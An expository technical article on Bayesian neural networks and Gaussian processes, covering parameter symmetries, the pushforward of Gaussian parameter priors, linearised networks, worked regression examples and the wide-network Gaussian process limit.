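# Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes: From a Distribution over Parameters to a Distribution over Functions

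## What are the parameter space, the function space and a Gaussian process?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are its weights and biases. Ordinary training finds one value for each parameter, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over them. Each setting of the parameters defines a function from inputs to outputs, so a distribution over parameters also defines a distribution over functions. In some cases the distribution over functions is a Gaussian process, a kind of random function for which prediction requires only linear algebra.

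*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) points out that a network with one fixed setting of its parameters cannot represent uncertainty about that setting, and that its predictions may be overconfident. Uncertainty also matters for sequential decisions, such as choosing the next scanning angle in tomography, where the best measurement is often the one with the most uncertain predicted result.

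### From parameters to functions

The parameter vector θ lists all P of the network's weights and biases, and f(x, θ) is the network's output at input x. Parameter space is the set of all such vectors. For a fixed θ, f(x, θ) is a function of x, and this function is a single point in function space. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the map from parameter vectors to functions the realization map. A fiber of this map is the set of all parameter vectors that give the same function, and it usually has many members.

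A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show this:

f(x) = a · max(0, wx + b)

The operation max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With w = 2, b = −2 and a = 3, the output is zero up to x = 1 and then climbs with slope 6. Doubling the first layer, to w = 4 and b = −4, and halving the second, to a = 1.5, leaves the output unchanged for every x. Any positive factor α works in place of 2, because max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the rule for a single unit as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α). One function therefore corresponds to a curve in parameter space that extends to infinity at both ends.

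Wider layers have more of this freedom. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for each hidden ReLU unit, plus d! ways of reordering a layer of d units along with their weights. A layer of ten units therefore has ten free factors and 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering preserves the network's function whenever all the units in the layer share an activation function, but continuous rescaling does not preserve it for activations such as tanh. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the function also stays the same if a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights all change sign.

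These symmetries explain all of the redundancy in tanh networks under known conditions, according to the results that Zhao and colleagues survey. ReLU networks can have redundancy that the symmetries don't explain. For example, the unit max(0, wx + b) gives the zero function both at w = 0, b = 0 and at w = 0, b = −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

Probability density is defined on parameter vectors and can vary greatly along a fiber. Under independent standard Gaussians on w, b and a, the density at (4, −4, 1.5) is about 5,600 times lower than at (2, −2, 3), although the two settings give the same function. In the lecture slides *Gaussian Processes*, Wilson (2026) goes as far as calling parameters in isolation "completely divorced from the statistical properties of a model". Predictions depend on how the parameters combine with the form of the network.

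### Prior, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameter vectors chosen before seeing the data. For networks it is often an independent Gaussian with mean zero on every parameter. The likelihood p(y | X, θ) is the probability density of the observed targets y at the training inputs X, supposing that θ is right. In regression the usual assumption is that each target equals the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

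p(θ | D) = p(y | X, θ) p(θ) / p(y | X)

Here D is the training data, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which is the integral of the numerator over all θ.

The posterior predictive is the distribution of the output at a new input x⋆, averaged over the posterior:

p(y⋆ | x⋆, D) = ∫ p(y⋆ | f(x⋆, θ)) p(θ | D) dθ

Training with a regulariser finds the MAP estimate, the parameter vector with the highest posterior density, and predicts from that alone instead of averaging predictions over the posterior. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, stress that the MAP estimate has no special role in the Bayesian calculation. Its prediction equals the mean of the predictive distribution for a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, but not in general.

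The same predictive distribution can also be an integral over functions:

p(y⋆ | x⋆, D) = ∫ p(y⋆ | f(x⋆)) p(f | D) df

Strictly speaking, the space of functions has too many dimensions for an ordinary density p(f). The textbook chapter *gaussian processes*, from Cambridge University Press, calls writing p(f) an abuse of notation, "but a useful and harmless one". It is harmless here because the calculation uses only the function's values at finitely many points, the training inputs and x⋆.

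### Why the two integrals agree

Suppose the posterior puts all its probability on three parameter vectors, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are rescaled copies of each other that compute the same function. The integral over parameters is then a sum of three terms, while the integral over functions is a sum of two, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The two integrals are equal because the first two parameter vectors make the same prediction.

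The pushforward does this merging in general. It is the distribution over functions that results from drawing θ at random and running the network, so the probability of any set of functions is the total probability of the parameter vectors that produce them. For any quantity g that depends on θ only through the function,

∫ g(f(·, θ)) p(θ | D) dθ = ∫ g(f) p(f | D) df

whenever p(f | D) is the exact pushforward of p(θ | D). The map does not need an inverse, so it makes no difference that many parameter vectors share a function. The predictive density of y⋆ is a quantity of this kind, since θ enters it only through f(x⋆, θ).

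Updating on data before or after moving from parameters to functions gives the same posterior over functions. One can update the prior over parameters and push the posterior forward, or push the prior forward and then update it. The two agree because the likelihood depends only on function values, so it is constant along each fiber (the set of parameters that give the same function) and multiplies the probability of the whole fiber by a single factor. The marginal likelihood is also the same, and Rasmussen and Williams write it both as an integral over weights and as an integral over function values.

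So if a calculation over parameters and a calculation over functions start from the same model and disagree, at least one of them contains an approximation. The approximation might be a Gaussian used in place of the true posterior, or a convenient random function used in place of the true pushforward. A function-space method may also start from a different prior, in which case the two calculations concern different models.

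### Gaussian processes

Sampling from a pushforward is easy: draw θ, then run the network. A formula for it is usually out of reach. Gaussian processes are the great exception. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two functions determine it completely. The mean function m(x) is the average height of the random function at x, and the kernel is the covariance between its values at two inputs:

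k(x, x′) = Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = E[f(x) f(x′)] − m(x) m(x′)

A function of two inputs can be a kernel only if the matrix of its values at any set of inputs is a valid covariance matrix. This means that no weighted sum of the random function's values at those inputs can have a negative variance.

Wilson's first example is a random straight line f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, where w₀ and w₁ are independent standard Gaussians. Its mean is zero and its kernel is k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. The variance is 1 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 3, and the values at 3 and −3 have covariance −8 because a line that is high on one side tends to be low on the other. Every value is a weighted sum of the same two Gaussians, so any collection of values is jointly Gaussian and the pushforward is exactly a Gaussian process. The one-unit ReLU network does not give a Gaussian process. With mean-zero Gaussians on w, b and a, the quantity wx +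 b is negative with probability one half, so the output is exactly zero with probability one half, whereas a Gaussian with positive variance takes any single value with probability zero.

We can also choose a kernel directly, without deriving it from a network. The squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) for a single input, gives a covariance of 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance one and 0.01 at distance three. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel are smooth and change noticeably over about one unit of x, a distance called the length-scale. Rasmussen and Williams note that this kernel corresponds to a Bayesian linear model with infinitely many basis functions, the fixed functions of x that the weights multiply. Working with the kernel avoids having to write down infinitely many weights.

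### Regression with a Gaussian process

Take a Gaussian process with mean zero and n noisy observations y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k⋆ the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and x⋆. Before any data arrive, the n targets and the unknown value f(x⋆) are jointly Gaussian. The targets have covariance K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and their covariances with f(x⋆) are the entries of k⋆. Conditioning a joint Gaussian on some of its coordinates leaves a Gaussian, here with

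posterior mean of f(x⋆) = k⋆ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance of f(x⋆) = k(x⋆, x⋆) − k⋆ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k⋆

With a single observation, the sums are short enough to do by hand. Suppose the kernel is the squared exponential, the noise variance is 0.25, and the observation is y = 2 at x = 0.

| New input | Posterior mean | Variance of the function value | Variance of a new noisy observation |
|---|---|---|---|
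| 0 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

At the observed input, the mean is below 2 because part of the observation may be noise. Three units away, the observation has almost no effect, so the mean and variance are close to their prior values of 0 and 1.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed targets. The formula for the variance does not include the targets, so changing an observation from 2 to 20 would leave both variance columns unchanged. An extreme observation can widen the error bars only if it leads someone to change the kernel or the noise level.

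Solving the n × n system is the slowest step, taking time proportional to n³. The equivalent calculation over the weights of a linear model takes time cubic in the number of weights, so Antorán Cabiscol prefers the function-space form when there are fewer observations, counted once per output dimension, than parameters.

### Uncertainty about the function and noise in the observations

The last two columns of the table differ by 0.25 in every row, which is the variance of the observation noise. More data will not reduce this noise. A hundred observations at x = 0 would reduce the variance of the function value there from 0.20 to about 0.0025, but the variance of the next observation there would still be just over 0.25.

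Authors use the term "predictive" differently. Rasmussen and Williams call the distribution of the function value the "predictive distribution" and add σ² only when predicting a noisy target. Antorán Cabiscol reserves "posterior predictive" for the distribution of the noisy target. Readers need to know whether each work's error bars include the noise before comparing them.

The kernel also affects how much of the scatter in a dataset counts as noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with length-scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed the length-scale at two wrong values and chose the other settings by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005 because a wigglier function could pass through nearly every point. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89 because real variation was treated as noise.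 The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original settings than for either alternative.

### The Jacobian and the linearised network

The random straight line gave a Gaussian process because it is linear in its parameters. A network is not, but close to any chosen parameter vector θ₀ it has a linear approximation. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at x with respect to its parameters, with one row per output and one column per parameter. Evaluated at θ₀, it gives the first-order linearisation

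f̃(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

This is linear in θ, apart from a constant, but it can still be a complicated function of x.

For the one-unit ReLU network, the derivatives with respect to w, b and a are ax, a and wx + b wherever wx + b is positive. At θ₀ = (2, −2, 3) and x = 2, the output is 6 and the Jacobian is (6, 3, 2). If wx + b is negative at θ₀, the output and the Jacobian are both zero, so the linearised output at that x stays at zero however far the parameters move.

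The linear approximation is accurate for small rescalings but not for large ones. A tiny rescaling moves θ in the direction (2, −2, −3). The Jacobian times that direction is 12 − 6 − 6 = 0, so to first order the linearised output stays the same, as the network's output does. The full rescaling to (4, −4, 1.5) leaves the network's output at 6 but changes the linearised output to 9. A full step in the direction (2, −2, −3) instead reaches (4, −4, 0), where the linearised output is still 6 but the network's output is 0. This mismatch causes trouble for Laplace approximations, which put a Gaussian around a trained parameter vector.

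## When does a Gaussian over parameters give exactly a Gaussian process over functions?

The random straight line was a Gaussian process because each of its values is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian parameters. The argument extends to every model of the form

f(x, θ) = f₀(x) + J(x)θ

where neither the number f₀(x) nor the row vector J(x) depends on θ. Such a model is linear in its parameters, but it can depend on x in any way. A cubic polynomial has this form, with f₀(x) = 0 and J(x) = (1, x, x², x³), and so does a linearised network. If the parameters are Gaussian, the function is exactly a Gaussian process, however few parameters there are.

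### The pushforward theorem

Let θ have a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ), with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then f is a Gaussian process with

mean m(x) = f(x, μ)

kernel k(x, x′) = J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ

For the proof, take any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers a₁, …, aₙ. The function values at these inputs are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them is Gaussian, where a constant counts as a Gaussian with zero variance. The weighted sum here is

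a₁f(x₁, θ) + … + aₙf(xₙ, θ) = [a₁f₀(x₁) + … + aₙf₀(xₙ)] + [a₁J(x₁) + … + aₙJ(xₙ)] θ

The first bracket is a constant and the second is a row vector that multiplies θ, so the expression is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of θ. It is Gaussian because θ is. This holds for any choice of inputs, so f is by definition a Gaussian process.

The mean is f₀(x) + J(x)μ, which is f(x, μ). Subtracting it from the function leaves J(x)(θ − μ), so the covariance between two values is

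E[J(x)(θ − μ)(θ − μ)ᵀJ(x′)ᵀ] = J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ

When the parameters are independent and all have variance s², the kernel is s²J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. Apart from the factor s², this is the neural tangent kernel, which also describes how very wide networks change during gradient training. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Immer and colleagues, 2019) uses this kernel with the Jacobian of a trained network.

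For a model with several outputs, J(x) has one row per output and the kernel's value is a matrix. Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) show in *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* that this multi-output process is equivalent to a single-output process that takes the output's index as an extra input. They also extend the theorem to neural operators, which are networks whose output is a function, such as the solution of a differential equation.

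Magnani and colleagues point out that the formulas for the mean and kernel hold for any parameter distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. However, the process is Gaussian only if the parameters are. Suppose two fair coins set the slope and the intercept of a line to +1 or −1. The mean is still zero and the kernel is still 1 + xx′, as for the Gaussian line. But only four lines are possible, and the value at x = 1 can only be −2, 0 or 2, so it is not Gaussian.

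### Few parameters make a degenerate process

A Gaussian process that comes from P parameters can vary in at most P independent ways. Rasmussen and Williams note in *Regression* that its values at more than P inputs have a singular covariance matrix, so some weighted sum of them has zero variance. For the random line, f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) is zero in every draw. Two noise-free observations at different inputs determine the whole line, so the posterior variance is zero even far from the data.

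It can be hard to see from the kernel alone how restricted a process's functions are. *Kernel-, mean- and noise-marginalised Gaussian processes for exoplanet transits and H₀ inference* (2023) proves that the kernel A² + B²xx′ is equivalent to a line whose intercept and slope have variances A² and B², so every function drawn from the process is a straight line. The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many parameters and no such restriction. To store it in parameter form on a computer, people usually approximate it with finitely many features, as the tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes.

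Drawing θ gives a random function that can be evaluated at any input later. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the alternative of choosing a set of inputs and drawing the function's values there from their joint Gaussian, without drawing any parameters.

### Updating the parameters and updating the function

The previous section showed that exact updating gives the same predictions in parameter space and in function space. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, both calculations have closed-form solutions, and a matrix identity converts one into the other.

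Let J without an argument be the n × P matrix whose rows are the Jacobians at the training inputs, and let j be the row J(x⋆) at a new input x⋆. The vector r contains the training targets minus the prior mean predictions. The noise variance is σ², and Σ is invertible.

**Parameter route.** Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density is

−|r − J(θ − μ)|² / (2σ²) − (θ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − μ) / 2

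This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic terms gives its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance:

A = Σ⁻¹ + JᵀJ/σ²

Completing the square gives the posterior mean, μ + A⁻¹Jᵀr/σ². The pushforward theorem applies to this Gaussian just as it did to the prior, so the function value at x⋆ has

mean f(x⋆, μ) + jA⁻¹Jᵀr/σ²

variance jA⁻¹jᵀ

**Function route.** The prior over functions is a Gaussian process with kernel J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ. The matrix of kernel values between training inputs is K = JΣJᵀ, and the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and x⋆ is JΣjᵀ. The regression formulas from the previous section, with the prior mean put back in, give

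mean f(x⋆, μ) + jΣJᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r

variance jΣjᵀ − jΣJᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹JΣjᵀ

**Why they agree.** Multiply A by ΣJᵀ:

AΣJᵀ = Jᵀ + JᵀJΣJᵀ/σ² = Jᵀ(K + σ²I)/σ²

Multiplying by A⁻¹ on the left and by (K + σ²I)⁻¹ on the right turns this into

ΣJᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ = A⁻¹Jᵀ/σ²

which makes the two means equal. For the variances to be equal, it is enough that

A⁻¹ = Σ − ΣJᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹JΣ

This is a case of the matrix inversion identity, also called the Woodbury identity. We can check it by multiplying the right-hand side by A. The first term becomes I + JᵀJΣ/σ², and the second becomes JᵀJΣ/σ² by the formula for AΣJᵀ, so their difference is I.

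The same algebra holds when we replace the row j with a stack of rows for several new inputs, so the covariances between predictions also agree. Both routes therefore give the same posterior process.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same conversion for a linearised network. It conditions the joint Gaussian of weights and targets to get a formula with an n × n inverse, then uses the Woodbury identity to rewrite that formula with a P × P inverse.

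The closed formulas depend on Gaussian noise. In classification, a linear model with Gaussian parameters still has a Gaussian process prior. The exact posteriors over parameters and functions still correspond, but neither is Gaussian, so both must be approximated.

### Which route is cheaper

The two routes solve linear systems of different sizes.

| | Parameter route | Function route |
|---|---|---|
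| Matrix to factorise | A, of size P × P | K + σ²I, of size n × n |
| Time to build it, with independent parameters | proportional to nP² | proportional to n²P |
| Time to factorise it | proportional to P³ | proportional to n³ |

For a linearised network with ten million parameters and a thousand observations, the matrix A has 10¹⁴ entries and would need 400 terabytes at four bytes each. K has a million entries and needs four megabytes. Most of the computation on the function route is in building K, since each entry is a sum over ten million parameters. For a straight line and a million observations, the parameter route takes far less computation because it needs only a 2 × 2 matrix.

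Some kernels require working with the distribution over functions because the equivalent parametric model has infinitely many parameters. One is the squared exponential kernel, which Rasmussen and Williams used to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. With 44,484 training cases, the exact computation needed a matrix with nearly two billion entries, which was impractical in 2006, so they used an approximation built on 4,096 of the cases. Its squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the test targets, compared with 7.5% for ordinary linear regression, which had only a few parameters to fit.

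When both P and n are large, neither exact calculation is practical, and the available approximations depend on whether one works in parameter space or function space. According to *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020), parameter-space approximations simplify the covariances between parameters, while function-space approximations reduce the number of data points. These approximations generally give different predictions, even though the exact calculations agree.

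### A line with one observation

The line f(x, θ) = θ₁x + θ₂ has independent standard Gaussians on its slope θ₁ and intercept θ₂. The noise variance is 1/9, and the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1/3. We want to predict the function value at x = 1.

On the parameter route, the Jacobian at the observed input is J = (1/3, 1). The posterior precision is

A = I + 9JᵀJ = [2, 3; 3, 10]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The determinant is 11, so the posterior covariance is

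A⁻¹ = (1/11) [10, −3; −3, 2]

and the posterior mean is A⁻¹ times 9Jᵀ = (3, 9)ᵀ, which is (3/11, 9/11). At x = 1 the new Jacobian is (1, 1), so the predicted value is 3/11 + 9/11 = 12/11. Its variance is the sum of all four entries of A⁻¹, which is (10 − 3 − 3 + 2)/11 = 6/11.

On the function route, the kernel is 1 + xx′. The prior variance is 10/9 at the observed input and 2 at x = 1, and the covariance between the two values is 4/3. The noisy observation has variance 10/9 + 1/9 = 11/9. Since there is only one observation, inverting the matrix means dividing by 11/9:

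mean = (4/3) / (11/9) = 12/11

variance = 2 − (4/3)² / (11/9) = 2 − 16/11 = 6/11

Both routes give a mean of about 1.09 and a variance of about 0.55.

### What function values reveal about the parameters

By the pushforward theorem, the parameter distribution determines the distribution over functions, but the distribution of function values at given inputs determines only part of the parameter distribution.

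Any parameter vector splits into two perpendicular parts. One is a combination of the rows of J, the Jacobians at the given inputs. The other is a vector v with Jv = 0, so moving along it leaves the function values at those inputs unchanged. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the matrix J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ recovers the visible part from the function values f:

visible part of θ = J⁺(f − f₀)

Here f₀ is the vector of offsets f₀(x) at the same inputs. Conversely, multiplying the visible part by J and adding f₀ gives back the function values, so each determines the other. The function values are Gaussian with mean m and covariance C exactly when the visible part is Gaussian with mean J⁺(m − f₀) and covariance J⁺C(J⁺)ᵀ. The invisible part can have any distribution and can depend on the visible part.

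In the example, the visible direction is (1, 3) and the invisible one is (3, −1), because 3 · (1/3) − 1 = 0. Moving along (3, −1) tilts the line about its point at x = 1/3. Under the prior, the value at that point has variance 10/9. A random horizontal line whose height has variance 10/9 gives the same distribution at x = 1/3, but its variance at x = 1 is 10/9 instead of 2. Tilting the line about x = 1/3 by a fixed amount, in a direction chosen by a coin toss, would make the value at x = 1 non-Gaussian while leaving the value at x = 1/3 Gaussian.

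For a line, the joint distribution of the outputs at two different inputs determines the distribution over parameters, because the two Jacobians span the whole parameter space. For some other models, even the distribution of the entire function doesn't determine it. For example, if f = (θ₁ + θ₂)x, drawing θ₁ and θ₂ from independent standard Gaussians gives the same process as fixing θ₂ at zero and drawing θ₁ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

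### The posterior keeps the prior where the data are silent

Changing the invisible part doesn't change the likelihood, so the data give no direct information about it. If the prior has the same variance s² in every direction, the visible and invisible parts are independent, so the invisible part has the same mean and variance in the posterior as in the prior. In formulas, if Jv = 0, then Av = v/s², so A⁻¹v = s²v.

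The example confirms this. Along (3, −1), the relevant combination of parameters is 3θ₁ − θ₂, whose prior variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Its posterior variance is

(9 · 10 + 2 · 3 · 3 + 2) / 11 = 110/11 = 10

The observation has not changed it. For θ₁ + 3θ₂, the combination along the visible direction, the variance falls from 10 to 10/11.

Most of the uncertainty at x = 1 comes from the direction that the observation could not reach. The new Jacobian (1, 1) equals 0.4 · (1, 3) + 0.2 · (3, −1), and the two directions are independent under the posterior, so the variance is

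0.16 · 10/11 + 0.04 · 10 = 0.145 + 0.4 = 0.545

A network with many more parameters than observations has many directions in parameter space that are invisible to the data. *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes confining inference to a subspace informed by the data as a mature technique for such problems. This saves work because only that subspace needs updating. But setting the variance of the other directions to zero, instead of leaving it at its prior value, would reduce the variance at x = 1 from 0.545 to 0.145.

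Equal prior variances matter here. If the intercept has prior variance 4 and the slope still has variance 1, then 3θ₁ − θ₂ has prior variance 13, and the same observation reduces it to about 10.9. The observation still doesn't measure 3θ₁ − θ₂ directly, but this prior correlates it with the function value at x = 1/3. For any prior, the observation leaves the distribution of the invisible part given the visible part unchanged.

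### When parameters multiply each other

The network f = w₁w₂x has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function. For every setting of the weights, the function is a straight line through the origin. It is linear in x but not in the parameters, because the weights multiply each other.

Give w₁ and w₂ independent standard normal distributions. The output has mean zero and variance x². Its kurtosis, the fourth moment about the mean divided by the square of the variance, is

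E[w₁⁴] E[w₂⁴] x⁴ / (x²)² = 3 · 3 = 9

at every x other than zero. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so this is not a Gaussian process. The output is more often close to zero than a Gaussian with the same variance, and also more often extreme: it falls more than three standard deviations from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

The kernel is xx′, the same as for the linear model f = wx with a single standard normal weight. A calculation that used only the mean and kernel would therefore give the same result for both models.

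After updating on data, the posterior mean of the weights also need not give the mean prediction, as it would in a linear model. Suppose we observe y = 1 at x = 1, again with noise variance 1/9. The posterior has two equal peaks, near (0.94, 0.94) and (−0.94, −0.94), because changing the sign of both weights leaves the function unchanged. The posterior mean of the weights is therefore (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero everywhere, which is not the mean prediction.

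How far the output is from Gaussian depends on the means and variances of the parameters. If both weights have mean 10 instead of zero, still with variance 1, the kurtosis of the output is only 3.06. Increasing both weights by 1 from (10, 10) changes their product by 21, and the linear approximation gives 20. The same step from (0, 0) changes the product by 1, but the linear approximation gives 0. Linearising at (0, 0) would therefore give a process with zero variance everywhere, although the true variance is x². *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* uses a ratio of first-order to second-order changes in the function to find directions in which a linearised posterior is unreliable.

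Products of more weights are further from Gaussian. The product of three independent standard normal weights has kurtosis 27, and each additional weight triples the kurtosis. Exact calculation may still be possible. For deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions, *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) derives exact noise-free predictive distributions for any dataset, width and depth. The formulas use Meijer G-functions, a broad family of special functions, whereas a Gaussian process needs only linear algebra.

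The same functions appear in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), which gives the output density of finite ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. The density has heavier tails in deeper networks. Widening the layers brings it closer to a Gaussian, because the output of a wide layer is a sum of many small random terms.

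## Why is a very wide random network close to a Gaussian process?

With independent standard normal weights, the output of the network f = w₁w₂x has kurtosis 9 instead of the Gaussian 3, as the previous section showed. If the hidden layer has m units instead of one, the output becomes a sum of m such products:

f(x) = (1/√m) (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ) x

The wⱼ are the weights into the hidden layer and the aⱼ are the weights out of it, all independent standard normals. The factor 1/√m keeps the variance at x² for every m.

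At x = 1, each product has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment 9. The fourth power of the sum expands into m fourth powers of single products, 3m(m − 1) terms that multiply the squares of two different products, and other terms that average to zero. The kurtosis is therefore

(9m + 3m(m − 1)) / m² = 3 + 6/m

so the excess over the Gaussian value shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

| Hidden units | Excess kurtosis | Chance of an output more than three standard deviations from zero |
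|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.31% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.27% |

### Neal's central limit argument

By the central limit theorem, a sum of m independent terms with mean zero, the same distribution and finite variance is close to Gaussian for large m, once we divide it by √m. In the 1990s Radford Neal applied this to networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = c + (1/√m) [a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x + bₘ)]

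Here φ is the activation function, each output weight aⱼ has variance σ_w², and the output bias c is Gaussian with variance σ_b². Many authors omit the factor 1/√m and give the output weights variance σ_w²/m instead, which is equivalent.

The argument also works for several inputs at once. Over k inputs, each hidden unit contributes a vector of k numbers. The vectors from different units are independent because no two units share a weight, and the central limit theorem also holds for vectors. The k outputs therefore approach a joint Gaussian, whichever inputs we choose. This limit is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). It has mean zero and kernel

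K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

where z and z′ are one hidden unit's pre-activations at the two inputs, meaning its weighted sums before the activation function.

The individual terms can be far from Gaussian. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs zero half of the time, but the probability that ten such units are all zero at a given input is only 1 in 1,024.

### Finite width makes the kernel random

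There is a second way to see the limit. Suppose we fix the hidden layer's weights and let only the output weights and bias vary. The network is then linear in its random parameters, so if these are Gaussian, the pushforward theorem makes it exactly a Gaussian process at any width. Its kernel is

σ_b² + (σ_w²/m) [φ(z₁)φ(z₁′) + … + φ(zₘ)φ(zₘ′)]

This kernel depends on the hidden weights, so it differs from one draw of the network to the next. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) therefore write the output distribution as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each value of the kernel. As the layer widens, the kernel, which is an average over units, approaches its expected value, so the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian.

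In the opening example, the random kernel at x = 1 is the average of the squares wⱼ². Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is √(2/m), which is 1.41 for one unit and 0.14 for a hundred. The output is non-Gaussian only because this kernel fluctuates, and the output's excess kurtosis is three times the kernel's variance, or 6/m again.

### The kernel of a deep network

In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, repeat Neal's argument layer by layer. For inputs with d coordinates, the recursion starts with the first pre-activations:

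K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

Each hidden layer then adds one step:

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). For each pair of inputs, a step therefore needs only these three numbers from the previous layer. The calculation involves no random weights, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on network width. Where the expectation has no closed form, Lee and colleagues approximate it numerically with a lookup table, which they reuse for every layer and every pair of inputs.

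ReLU has a closed form, which Cho and Saul derived in 2009. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and v, then

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

Take two inputs whose pre-activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and set the bias variance to zero. The angle is π/2, so the bracket equals 1 and the new covariance is σ_w²/2π. For an input paired with itself, the angle is zero and the bracket equals π, so the new variance is σ_w²/2. The correlation between the outputs is

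(σ_w²/2π) / (σ_w²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

We can check this without the formula. The mean of max(0, u) is 1/√(2π), and uncorrelated Gaussians are independent, so E[max(0, u) max(0, v)] is the square of that mean, 1/(2π). The mean of max(0, u)² is 1/2, because half of the Gaussian's second moment comes from positive values. Dividing the first result by the second gives a correlation of 1/π. It is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative and so share a positive mean.

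Applying the formula again gives correlations of 0.49 after a second hidden layer and 0.60 after a third. Lee and colleagues note that ReLU correlations tend to 1 with depth whatever the weight and bias variances, so a very deep ReLU kernel hardly distinguishes one input from another. With tanh, all inputs become alike with depth when the bias variance dominates, and even similar inputs become dissimilar when the weight variance dominates. In their image-classification experiments, Gaussian processes with these kernels were most accurate near the boundary between the two regimes, where the kernel loses information about the inputs most slowly.

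### Letting all the layers widen together

Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting from the input, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian values. In a real network, every layer is finite, so the kernel computed from the first hidden layer is random. The units of the second hidden layer all depend on this kernel, which makes them uncorrelated but not independent. The ordinary central limit theorem therefore does not apply to their sum.

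Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the Gaussian process limit when all layers widen at once. The depth is fixed, the layers may grow at different rates, and the weights and biases are independent Gaussians. The activation function φ must be continuous and lie within a linear envelope, meaning |φ(u)| ≤ A + B|u| for some constants A and B. ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations satisfy this condition.

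The units in a layer are dependent, but reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The proof uses a 1958 central limit theorem for sequences with this symmetry. Among other conditions, the theorem requires the squares of different terms to become uncorrelated in the limit. This condition holds because the random kernel that the units share converges to a constant.

Matthews and colleagues also measured how close finite networks are to the limit. They compared the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks at ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process. The distance between the two sets of samples fell with width at every depth they tried. At a given width, deeper networks were further from the Gaussian process.

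### When the limit fails

The argument requires independent weights with finite variance, output weights whose variance scales as 1/width, and many units in every hidden layer.

If the output weights keep the same variance at every width m, the variance of the output grows in proportion to m. If their variance shrinks as 1/m², the sum over hidden units vanishes as m grows, and only the output bias remains.

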